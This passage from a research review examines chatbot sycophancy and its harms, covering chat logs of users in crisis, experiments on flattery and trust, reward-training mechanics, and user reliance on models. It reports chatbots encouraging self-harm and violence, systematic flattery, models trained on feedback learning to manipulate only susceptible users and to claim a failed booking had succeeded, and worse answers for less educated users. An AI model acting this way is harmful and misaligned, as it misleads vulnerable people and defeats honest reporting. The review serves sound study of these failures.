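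One of the 19 users believed that the chatbot was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. The user told the chatbot "I am so fucking in love with you", felt watched, and died by suicide while messaging it.

The log can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but it could be consistent with at least three accounts of the chatbot's part in the death. The user might have become psychotic before the conversations and followed the same course without them, in which case the log only documents the illness. The chatbot might have worsened an illness that the user would otherwise have survived. Or the conversations might have started the delusions in someone who had been well.

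An investigator choosing between these accounts would need to know about the person's earlier health, sleep, medication and drug use, and whether friends had noticed a change before the first worrying message. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses, and chat logs often cover only part of a person's history with chatbots. Even a full medical history wouldn't show for certain what would have happened without the chatbot.

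The order of events can help show whether the conversations contributed. Another of the 19 began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The false belief seems to have grown out of the conversations, which makes it more plausible that they played a part. But an illness could still have begun during those weeks for other reasons and taken its theme from whatever the person was doing at the time.

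The logs are much better evidence of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after about 56% of them, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. It encouraged violent thoughts after a third of the 82 messages about violence towards others, according to the paper's main figures, though one passage gives 17%. The replies that encouraged harm were dangerous whether or not the chatbot had caused the crisis.

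Courts now also have to consider whether chatbots caused harm to users. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. By February 2026, a California court had combined a number of such cases into a single proceeding. OpenAI argues that the first filings often leave out many of the circumstances. This argument serves the company's interests, but it is fair, because an extract from a chat log leaves out most of a person's life.

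A trial can draw on medical records and witnesses that researchers working from logs don't have, and may give a better account of why one person died. But it can't show how much chatbots raise the risk for lonely, distressed or attached people in general, because such cases involve only people who have already come to harm.

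## How flattery affects the users who trust most

Chat logs can show how often an assistant flatters users, but they are poor evidence of how flattery affects them, because many users ask for it. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude's replies could distort a user's beliefs, it was most often because Claude agreed with something the user already thought, and rarely because it made something up. Most of these users sought agreement, with questions such as "am I crazy?", and built on it when they got it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning which users get flattering replies.

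### One flattering conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. Some participants read a reply that took the person's side, and others read one that agreed with the forum.

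In the third experiment, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict in their lives. The conflicts were fairly minor, such as a partner's annoyance about contact with an ex. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the difference that flattery made, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
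|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller but still noticeable when people discussed their own conflicts. Judging from the margins of error, the effect sizes (d) in the live chat were about 0.6 for people's belief that they were in the right and 0.3 for trust.

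Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One reason may be that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

The "dependence" in the paper's title means how likely participants said they were to use the model again for similar questions, not emotional dependence. The researchers did not check whether anyone used it again.

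The experiments also compared a model that took people's side with one that condemned them, so some of the gap in trust may come from people rating the condemning model lower for its harshness. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Whether trusting users are easier to flatter

None of the traits that Cheng and colleagues measured significantly changed how flattery affected participants' trust, their ratings of the replies' quality, or their willingness to return. This counts against the idea that flattery affects only vulnerable people. The participants were ordinary adults with an average age in the late thirties, and flattery raised their trust on average.

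The study is weaker evidence that flattery affects vulnerable people no more than anyone else. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report measuring age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, how much people used it, how many AI models they had heard of, and personality. The personality test was very rough, with ten questions for five traits. The list does not include loneliness, distress, attachment anxiety or health literacy, so the experiments did not test most of the traits that earlier studies link to stronger bonds.

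The live chat experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between users. Suppose flattery raised trust in the model's competence by 0.43 points for the average person and by 0.63 points for someone one standard deviation higher on some trait. Judging by the reported margins of error, an experiment of this size would detect that difference only about half the time, and less often after correcting for the number of traits tested.

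Two results suggest that people who think well of AI may be easier to sway, even if their trust rises no more than other people's. In the first experiment, flattery was more effective at convincing people they were right if they had favourable attitudes to AI. In the second, it was more effective at convincing people who saw the adviser as objective, and made them less willing to repair the conflict. But participants gave these opinions after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because it had just told them they were right.

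A randomised comparison in the second experiment gives less support to the idea that trust makes people easier to sway. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People who thought the adviser was an AI trusted its competence 0.56 points less and its integrity 1.09 points less, but flattery changed their view of the dispute about as much as it did for those who thought the adviser was a person. General scepticism about AI apparently does little to protect people from being swayed by flattery.

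A friendly tone did not make flattery more persuasive, and it may have weakened flattery's effect on trust. In a neutral tone, flattery raised trust in the model's integrity by 0.61 points. The paper's coefficients imply that this gain almost disappeared in a warm, chatty tone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites another experiment in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner lowered trust because people found it insincere.

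### Three weeks of flattery

Some of the same researchers then tested what happens when people keep returning to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison instead of a critical one. GPT-4o wrote the neutral chatbot's replies, and a second step removed any praise or agreement.

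The main study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and persisted. People also felt almost as well understood by the flattering chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot.

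Users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70; d = 0.20), though they spent about as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood effortlessly by a chatbot makes ordinary conversation feel like hard work. Their results from a separate experiment are consistent with this. After one flattering conversation, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18), and felt less need to discuss the matter further (d = 0.26).

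The team tested another 1,099 people and found no sign that one flattering conversation made them blame the person they had argued with more than a neutral conversation did.

The result for satisfaction is less certain than the one for advice, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the group without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured it. The difference of 0.19 points may therefore have arisen because the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction slightly, rather than because the flattering one lowered it. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the difference would grow, fade or lead anyone to see less of their friends.

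This study tested some of the traits missing from the earlier experiments. The effects on the main outcomes, including the preference for AI advice, were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. This is the most direct evidence here on whether flattery affects trusting users most, and it suggests that it doesn't, or not by much. Satisfaction was not a main outcome, though, so lonely users could still have lost more of it.

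### Who chooses the flattering chatbot

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, in random order and without labels, and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

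People may prefer a chatbot they know is agreeable, even if they don't rate its advice more highly. This resembles the finding that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, even though they don't think it is more capable. However, 45.4% of participants preferred something other than flattery, even after only three rounds of conversation with each chatbot.

Reddit posts give some idea of why people react differently to flattery. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating, and some tested for it by presenting a bad business idea or pretending to be somebody else. But users who described trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirmation and said it helped.

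Someone who hears only criticism at home might reasonably value a kind word from a chatbot, and the comfort can be real even if the praise is indiscriminate. But the same user may also need to hear that a plan is dangerous. Reddit posts cannot show how often comfort turns into bad advice, because users who believed the flattery had less reason to complain about it.

### How ratings teach a model to flatter

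People's preference for flattery would matter less if it affected only which chatbot they chose. It can also change the chatbot itself, because companies use ratings in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the method. Applied to an invented exchange with Denise, the letting agent, it works like this:

1. Denise asks whether she was right to send a tenant an angry letter. The assistant says that she was, and she clicks the thumbs-up button.
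2. The company combines her rating with many others to build a reward signal, a score for how much users are likely to approve of a reply.
3. In the next round of training, the model writes replies to many prompts. The company scores them on approval and on other qualities, such as accuracy and safety.
4. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If agreement tends to earn approval, the model learns to agree more often.
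5. The new model goes out to users, who rate its replies in turn.

The other scores can hold flattery in check, but only if they carry enough weight. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the flattering reply wins when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which happens once w exceeds about 0.43. A company that raised the weight from 0.40 to 0.45 would have made a small change to the formula, but the better-scoring reply would now be the flattering one.

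Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

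OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but asking users whether they like a model will not reveal a fault that they like.

Users approved of Claude conversations with potential for distortion at above-average rates, which suggests the same incentive exists elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer, sometimes favoured replies with this potential.

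The approval figures are limited because only some users leave ratings, and people may rate a conversation about their marriage differently from one about code. Timing is also a problem, because Denise clicks the button when she feels relieved, not a week later when the tenant complains to her employer. Even later ratings might have been favourable, though, because most users who had clearly adopted a false belief during a conversation with Claude expressed continued belief rather than regret.

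### Flattering only the users who reward it

On some subjects, most people would object to validation. For example, few users who mention a relapse into drug use want a chatbot to encourage it. If the model treated everyone alike, the majority's disapproval would outweigh the approval of the few who want encouragement.

Suppose 2% of users reward validation with a score of 1, the other 98% penalise it with a score of −0.2, and an honest reply scores 0 with everyone. A model that validates everybody gets an average score of

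0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−0.2) = −0.176

so training would discourage it. A model that validates only the 2% gets

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = +0.02

which is better than being honest with everybody. Training therefore rewards a model for telling the two groups apart.

The model doesn't have to identify the 2% perfectly. If it validates a share h of them and mistakenly validates a share f of everyone else, its average score is 0.02h − 0.196f, which is above zero whenever h is more than 9.8 times f. For example, a model that validated half of the 2% and one in 25 of the others would still score slightly above zero.

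Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that a model can learn to manipulate the users who are most susceptible. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small, already safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the model as if it were a therapist about temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. The background information described this second group as gullible or too dependent on their chatbot therapist.

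Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else proper advice. The result also held when those users were described in terms other than "gullible." Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference between this model and the original, because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

The team's remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped more, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In a separate task, the model had learned to tell users it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. With the filter, it learned instead to talk users out of the trip.

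The main weakness of these experiments is that other language models played the users. The researchers decided in advance that dependent users would reward harmful advice, but real people who depend on a chatbot may not. Approval of flattery may also extend beyond a small group, since the average participant in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies more highly. In the example above, if more than one user in six rewarded validation, a model would score higher by validating everyone than by being honest, without having to identify which users to flatter. Targeting is a greater concern where most people would object to validation, as with drugs or violence.

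Other evidence supports the general mechanism more than the targeting. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from real people made models better at convincing them that wrong answers were right. The GPT-4o update then showed that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI noticed quickly partly because the model flattered so many people. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, the averages might have looked normal.

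Memory could make it easier for an assistant to tailor flattery to vulnerable users, because a model with notes on someone's divorce and sleepless nights has more information about that person than one given a single question. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Training a model to be warm

A company could also make its model less truthful just by making it friendlier, without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested them on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

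The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals. In percentage points, the increases were:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

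In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), most models say that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, but a warm model calls coughing an "interesting response" to one.

The result for sadness is worrying because distressed people are among those most likely to ask a chatbot for support. The preprint of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) described the loss of reliability as nearly doubling when users were sad. The published version puts the increase at 60%, because it compares 11.9 points with 7.4 instead of an earlier estimate of 6.8.

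Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness, unlike sadness, made no significant difference, and deference narrowed the gap. The finding about sadness therefore does not extend to vulnerability in general. On this evidence, users who feel close to a warm model or look up to it are not more likely to be misled by it for that reason. Users who trust the model may still be worse off if they are less likely to check its answers, but the experiment had no human participants, so it could not test this.

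Several checks suggest that the warmth itself caused the errors. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the difference in errors. Simply instructing a model to be warm produced similar errors, though smaller and less consistent ones.

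Errors may have risen partly because people who write kindly often avoid contradicting anyone, so a model that learns to sound kind may also learn to avoid contradiction. This would reconcile the result with Cheng and colleagues' finding that tone made little difference to people's judgement. Their experiment changed only the tone of replies, whereas training for a new tone in the warmth study also changed the content.

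The warmth study doesn't prove that a kind chatbot must be inaccurate. A company could train on examples of warm disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, and commercial training is more elaborate than the study's method. Whether a chatbot can be both warm and accurate matters for therapy chatbots, because users who form a stronger bond with them tend to improve more. Before relying on that bond, their makers would need to check that the friendlier version still corrects sad users when they are wrong.

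### Sycophancy in current models

The first part of Cheng and colleagues' paper is the broadest comparison of models, testing 11 of them on personal questions. Among replies that took a clear stance, the models endorsed the user's actions or plans about 87% of the time on general advice questions, compared with 39% for human advisers. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed the user, and endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, seems to be an average of these gaps, so it is best read as 49 percentage points.

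These rates include only replies that took a clear enough stance, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027 replies to general advice questions. When the researchers counted every reply, most models still endorsed users more often than humans did, but Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model explicitly endorsed them less often on those questions. Sycophancy is therefore common but not inevitable, and it varies between models. For example, when a user planned to keep someone waiting for a video call without explanation, GPT-5 called this a boundary and offered wording for it, while Gemini called it passive-aggressive.

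Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced them, so the rates are a baseline and shouldn't be used to describe the assistants people use in late 2026. The three-week study ran in early 2026, but it used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o with instructions to flatter, so it isn't a guide to current models either.

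After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. But complaints continued after GPT-5 came out. One Reddit user with health anxiety wrote that the model agreed with everything and gave illness statistics that made the anxiety worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations with Claude, in which sycophancy occurred most often in relationship advice. Users could push the model towards validation by persisting. Companies can make a model less likely to give in, but many users will keep asking for agreement, and a model that learns from their approval will still be rewarded for agreeing.

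## When a user should defer to a model

Flattery makes a model's answers less reliable, but strong trust in a model isn't a mistake in itself. Someone who accepts answers from a model that is usually right will usually be right too, and the people who know least about a subject often gain the most. A pharmacist who asks a good model about a dose would probably have got the dose right anyway, while a patient who has never heard of the drug may get a sound answer instead of guessing. The hospital patients with low health literacy who warmed to the virtual nurse had good reason to follow its advice, because doctors had reviewed the script.

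A sensible rule is for users to defer when the model is more likely than they are to be right about the specific question, because a model that is accurate on average can still be much less accurate on some questions than on others. Denise, the invented letting agent, has good reason to defer to her assistant on grammar, but not on what a tenant meant in a phone call that only she heard.

The rule applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether Denise should forgive a boyfriend depends on what she values, and no model can be more likely than she is to get that right. The rule also applies only when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. Suppose a forager doubts that a mushroom is safe to eat, and a model that is right nine times in ten identifies it as edible. The model is probably right, but she should still leave the mushroom alone, because eating a poisonous one is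 much worse than passing up an edible one.

To apply the rule, people need to know roughly how reliable they are, and many misjudge this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measured the error by subtracting the number of questions people got right from the number they thought they got right. Those who overrated themselves relied on an AI system less appropriately. People can also overrate themselves while using AI, as participants did when they solved law school problems with ChatGPT.

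They also need to know how reliable the model is on this kind of question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence the system stated. Judging a model by its observed accuracy is sensible, but it requires feedback. Denise finds out quickly if a recipe fails, but she may never learn that a clause in a tenant's letter was unenforceable. So the people who would gain most from deferring are often the least able to tell whether they should.

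### Measuring good reliance

A trust questionnaire can't show whether people follow the rule. How often they agree with the model can't show it either, because they might have reached the same answers alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure reliance more directly. In 20 of them, participants answered a question, saw the AI's advice and then answered again.

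Ten of the experiments used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Both count only the cases in which one side starts out right and the other wrong:

switching rate = times a wrong user switches to the model's right answer / times the user starts wrong and the model is right

resistance rate = times a right user keeps their answer against the model's wrong one / times the user starts right and the model is wrong

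(The technical names are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the user and the model are both right on 40, only the model is right on another 40, only the user on 10, and neither on the last 10. The user would score 50 alone and 80 by always deferring to the model.

Now suppose the user tries to be selective. She switches to the model's answer in 30 of the 40 cases where only the model is right, a switching rate of 75%. She keeps her own answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only she is right, a resistance rate of 80%. Her score is 40 + 30 + 8 = 78, slightly lower than if she had accepted all the model's answers.

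In general, being selective beats full deference only when

resistance rate × questions only the user gets right > (1 − switching rate) × questions only the model gets right

Here the left side is 8 and the right side is 10. Even with the same resistance, she would have to switch in more than 32 of the 40 cases to come out ahead.

The same skill helps a user far more when they are about as reliable as the model. If the user and the model were each the only one right on 25 questions, always deferring and never deferring would both score 65, while a user with these switching and resistance rates would score about 79. Advice to "think critically" about AI is therefore more useful to people who know something about the subject than to people who know almost nothing. How well the second group does depends largely on whether the model is reliable enough to defer to.

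### When the model echoes the user

All of this assumes that the model reaches its answer independently. Training on users' approval can teach a model to agree with them instead. Suppose that the model in the example adopts the user's answer in half of all the cases where they would have disagreed, whether or not the user is right:

| | Independent model | Echoing model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 45 |
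| Only the model right | 40 | 20 |
| Only the user right | 10 | 5 |
| Neither right | 10 | 30 |
| Score with full deference | 80 | 65 |
| Score with the same switching and resistance rates | 78 | 64 |

The user who defers loses 15 points and the selective user loses 14, so being selective offers almost no protection. A more careful user loses even more, 20 points. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and she checks a reliable source whenever the model disagrees with her. With the independent model, she catches every mistake that only one of them makes and scores 90. With the echoing model, she scores 70, because half of the disagreements that would have prompted her to check are gone.

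Agreement also becomes weaker evidence. When the independent model agrees with her, they are right 40 times out of 50, or 80%. When the echoing model agrees with her, they are right 45 times out of 75, or 60%. She cannot see this from the conversation, and will probably feel more confident because the echoing model agrees with her more often.

The two measures also miss the problem. She still switches in 15 of 20 cases and resists in 4 of 5, so neither rate changes. An older measure, the share of the model's wrong answers that the user accepts, rises from 12 in 20 to 31 in 35. Researchers often prefer the newer pair because the older measure counts cases where the user and the model were both wrong from the start, but a sycophantic model does most of its damage in those cases.

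Real models can repeat a user's mistakes even when no one has asked them to agree. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four leading models of the time on recent news. They were 88% to 96% accurate on well-formed questions. When a question contained a factual mistake, such as mixing up two events, the gap between the best and worst model widened from 8 to 51 percentage points, and most of the time the models confidently built their answers on the mistake. A model's accuracy on well-formed questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will answer someone whose questions contain errors, as a beginner's often will.

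Personalisation might have a similar effect. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a simulation in which larger language models taught facts to small ones that stood in for users. The small models' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger models had been personalised. Small models are a doubtful substitute for people, but the result is a reason to test whether a chatbot's memory of a user affects the accuracy of its answers as well as their style.

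A user can recover some of the lost signal by writing down an answer before asking the model, and not revealing it. This is easy with a question about a drug dose but much harder with a quarrel, because the user's account of who did what usually gives away the answer they hope for.

### Advice from a friendly or familiar assistant

*Personalized to Persuade* tested whether warmth and personal references make people defer more to a model. In the study, 407 British adults read an assessment of a system of automatic flood barriers planned by Harborview, an invented city. Experts in the assessment recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4.

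The assistant told every participant that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same counterarguments each time. With some participants it was warm, praising their questions and using emojis. With others it tailored its explanations, drawing analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The rest got both treatments or neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. With both, the difference from the plain version was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that the personal references diluted the arguments.

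Decisions barely depended on the style. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever version they got. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

Neither warmth nor tailoring changed how much people trusted the assistant. The more people trusted its competence, the more likely they were to reject the budget, while emotional trust, such as feeling comfortable with the assistant, did not predict the decision. This fits the earlier distinction between bonding with an assistant and relying on it. But participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just agreed with it.

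The researchers conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to experts. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the assistant came second and could answer questions, while the experts' view was a text that people had already read. No group heard the same counterarguments from a person. Some participants may also have found the arguments convincing, which is different from deferring. And since the invented budget had no correct level, we can't tell whether those who changed their minds decided better or worse.

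### Showing the model's uncertainty

If a model could indicate when it was likely to be wrong, users could apply the deference rule to each answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of indicating likely errors. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before answering.

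| What participants saw | Effect compared with no information about uncertainty |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking elsewhere |
| Uncertain words highlighted in red | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. Participants may have assumed that unhighlighted words had been verified, and relied on the detailed scores instead of checking. The displays also looked very different from one another, so the amount of detail may not explain the results. With about 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

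The wording of a warning can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a result in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Hedging every answer can make people reject good advice along with bad, much as the text about ChatGPT did with the Estonian pupils.

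A warning that appears only on wrong answers would avoid this problem, but it would improve the user's score only if she had a better answer. In the worked example, the independent model is wrong on 20 questions and the user knows the answer to only 10 of them, so perfect warnings would raise the score from 80 to 90 at most. If she knew only two, they would raise it to 82. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that the same paper cites, confidence scores changed which advice people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. For a person who knows little, a warning is useful mainly as a reason to ask someone else, which is hard for users who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody to ask.

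### Explanations and thinking first

Explanations help when they are easier to check than the problem is to solve. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. Most people can check a suggested train connection against a timetable faster than they could find the connection themselves. Checking the reasoning behind a diagnosis may take as much medical knowledge as making it, so a patient can do little more than judge whether it sounds plausible.

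An explanation can still help a user who can't spot the model's errors. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected how often users who were wrong switched to correct advice, but had no significant effect on how often users who were right resisted incorrect advice. If an explanation raised switching in the worked example from 30 cases to 36, the user would score 84, more than she would by deferring every time. But the same explanation might also persuade her to give up some of her correct answers.

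Links to sources carry a similar risk. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer. A citation helps only if the user opens it and can judge what it contains.

A third approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of interruption cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis list it, along with getting a second opinion, among the methods that improved reliance, whereas displays of uncertainty and two common kinds of explanation had no clear effect. *AI Watchdog* also describes cognitive forcing as more dependable for one-off decisions than explanations are. However, it takes effort, and people may not welcome it in an app they opened to save time.

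Cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think before accepting an AI's answer, doesn't work for everyone. In a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three versions of it failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition (those who don't enjoy effortful thinking). These prompts may therefore do least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without thinking about it.

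It is unclear how far these results apply to people attached to a chatbot. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, often doing tasks unrelated to their own lives. Few studies tracked how reliance changed over time. A person who has confided in a companion for an hour may also never reach a clear decision that a prompt could interrupt. *AI Watchdog* found no earlier test of cognitive forcing against manipulative tactics in longer conversations.

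### Whether some users get worse answers

The deference rule would be harder to apply if a model were less reliable for some users than for others. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, the biographies differed only in education and country. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 school-level science questions that each model answered correctly.

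| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| More educated, US | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| More educated, Iran | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated, US | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated, Iran | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Its results therefore look more like confusion than a penalty for having less education. The pattern was more consistent with other biographies. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for people who wrote in non-native English.

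Some of the drop in Claude's score came from refusals, which counted as failures. Across both sets of questions, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to answer one such user's question about the timing of ovulation, saying the topic was unrelated to fishing and old cars, the interests in his biography, but it answered the same question for others. Some replies imitated broken English.

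Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. One introduced Alexei, who fishes in a small Russian village and says "book learning not my strong". Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, and the text may have prompted the model to role-play. A chatbot with a memory feature might store similar facts about a real user, but they would be scattered over months of conversation.

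Later tests differ on which users get worse answers. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), Claude models gave less accurate answers to people described as having basic reading skills, though the size of the difference varied between models. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which tested drug-safety predictions, GPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated people, and a medical version of Llama did worse for postgraduates than for people with little schooling.

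### Whether the gap persists in 2026

In February 2026, MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* brought new attention to Poole-Dayan and colleagues' work after a conference presentation that January. But GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the other two models in 2024, so the article isn't evidence about current models.

Newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, still answer differently depending on the user's stated identity, though the differences are usually smaller. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 identities, such as a college graduate, a Hindu or an unemployed person. Llama 3.3's accuracy on questions about misconceptions differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. Across the three models tested, factual accuracy varied most with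 education, but that alone doesn't show that less educated users got the least accurate answers.

Measurements of Llama's internal activity suggested that the user's identity changed which answer the model gave, but not the factual knowledge stored in it. Removing irrelevant personal details from the question cut the differences in answers between users by an average of 77%. Telling the model to ignore those details worked much less consistently.

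How people write may matter more than how they describe themselves, because every message shows their writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real writing requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency, then gave a sample of 5,000 versions to 34 open-weight models. Reply quality fell by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5 for each step down a four-level scale in an aspect of fluency, such as spelling or the development of ideas. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

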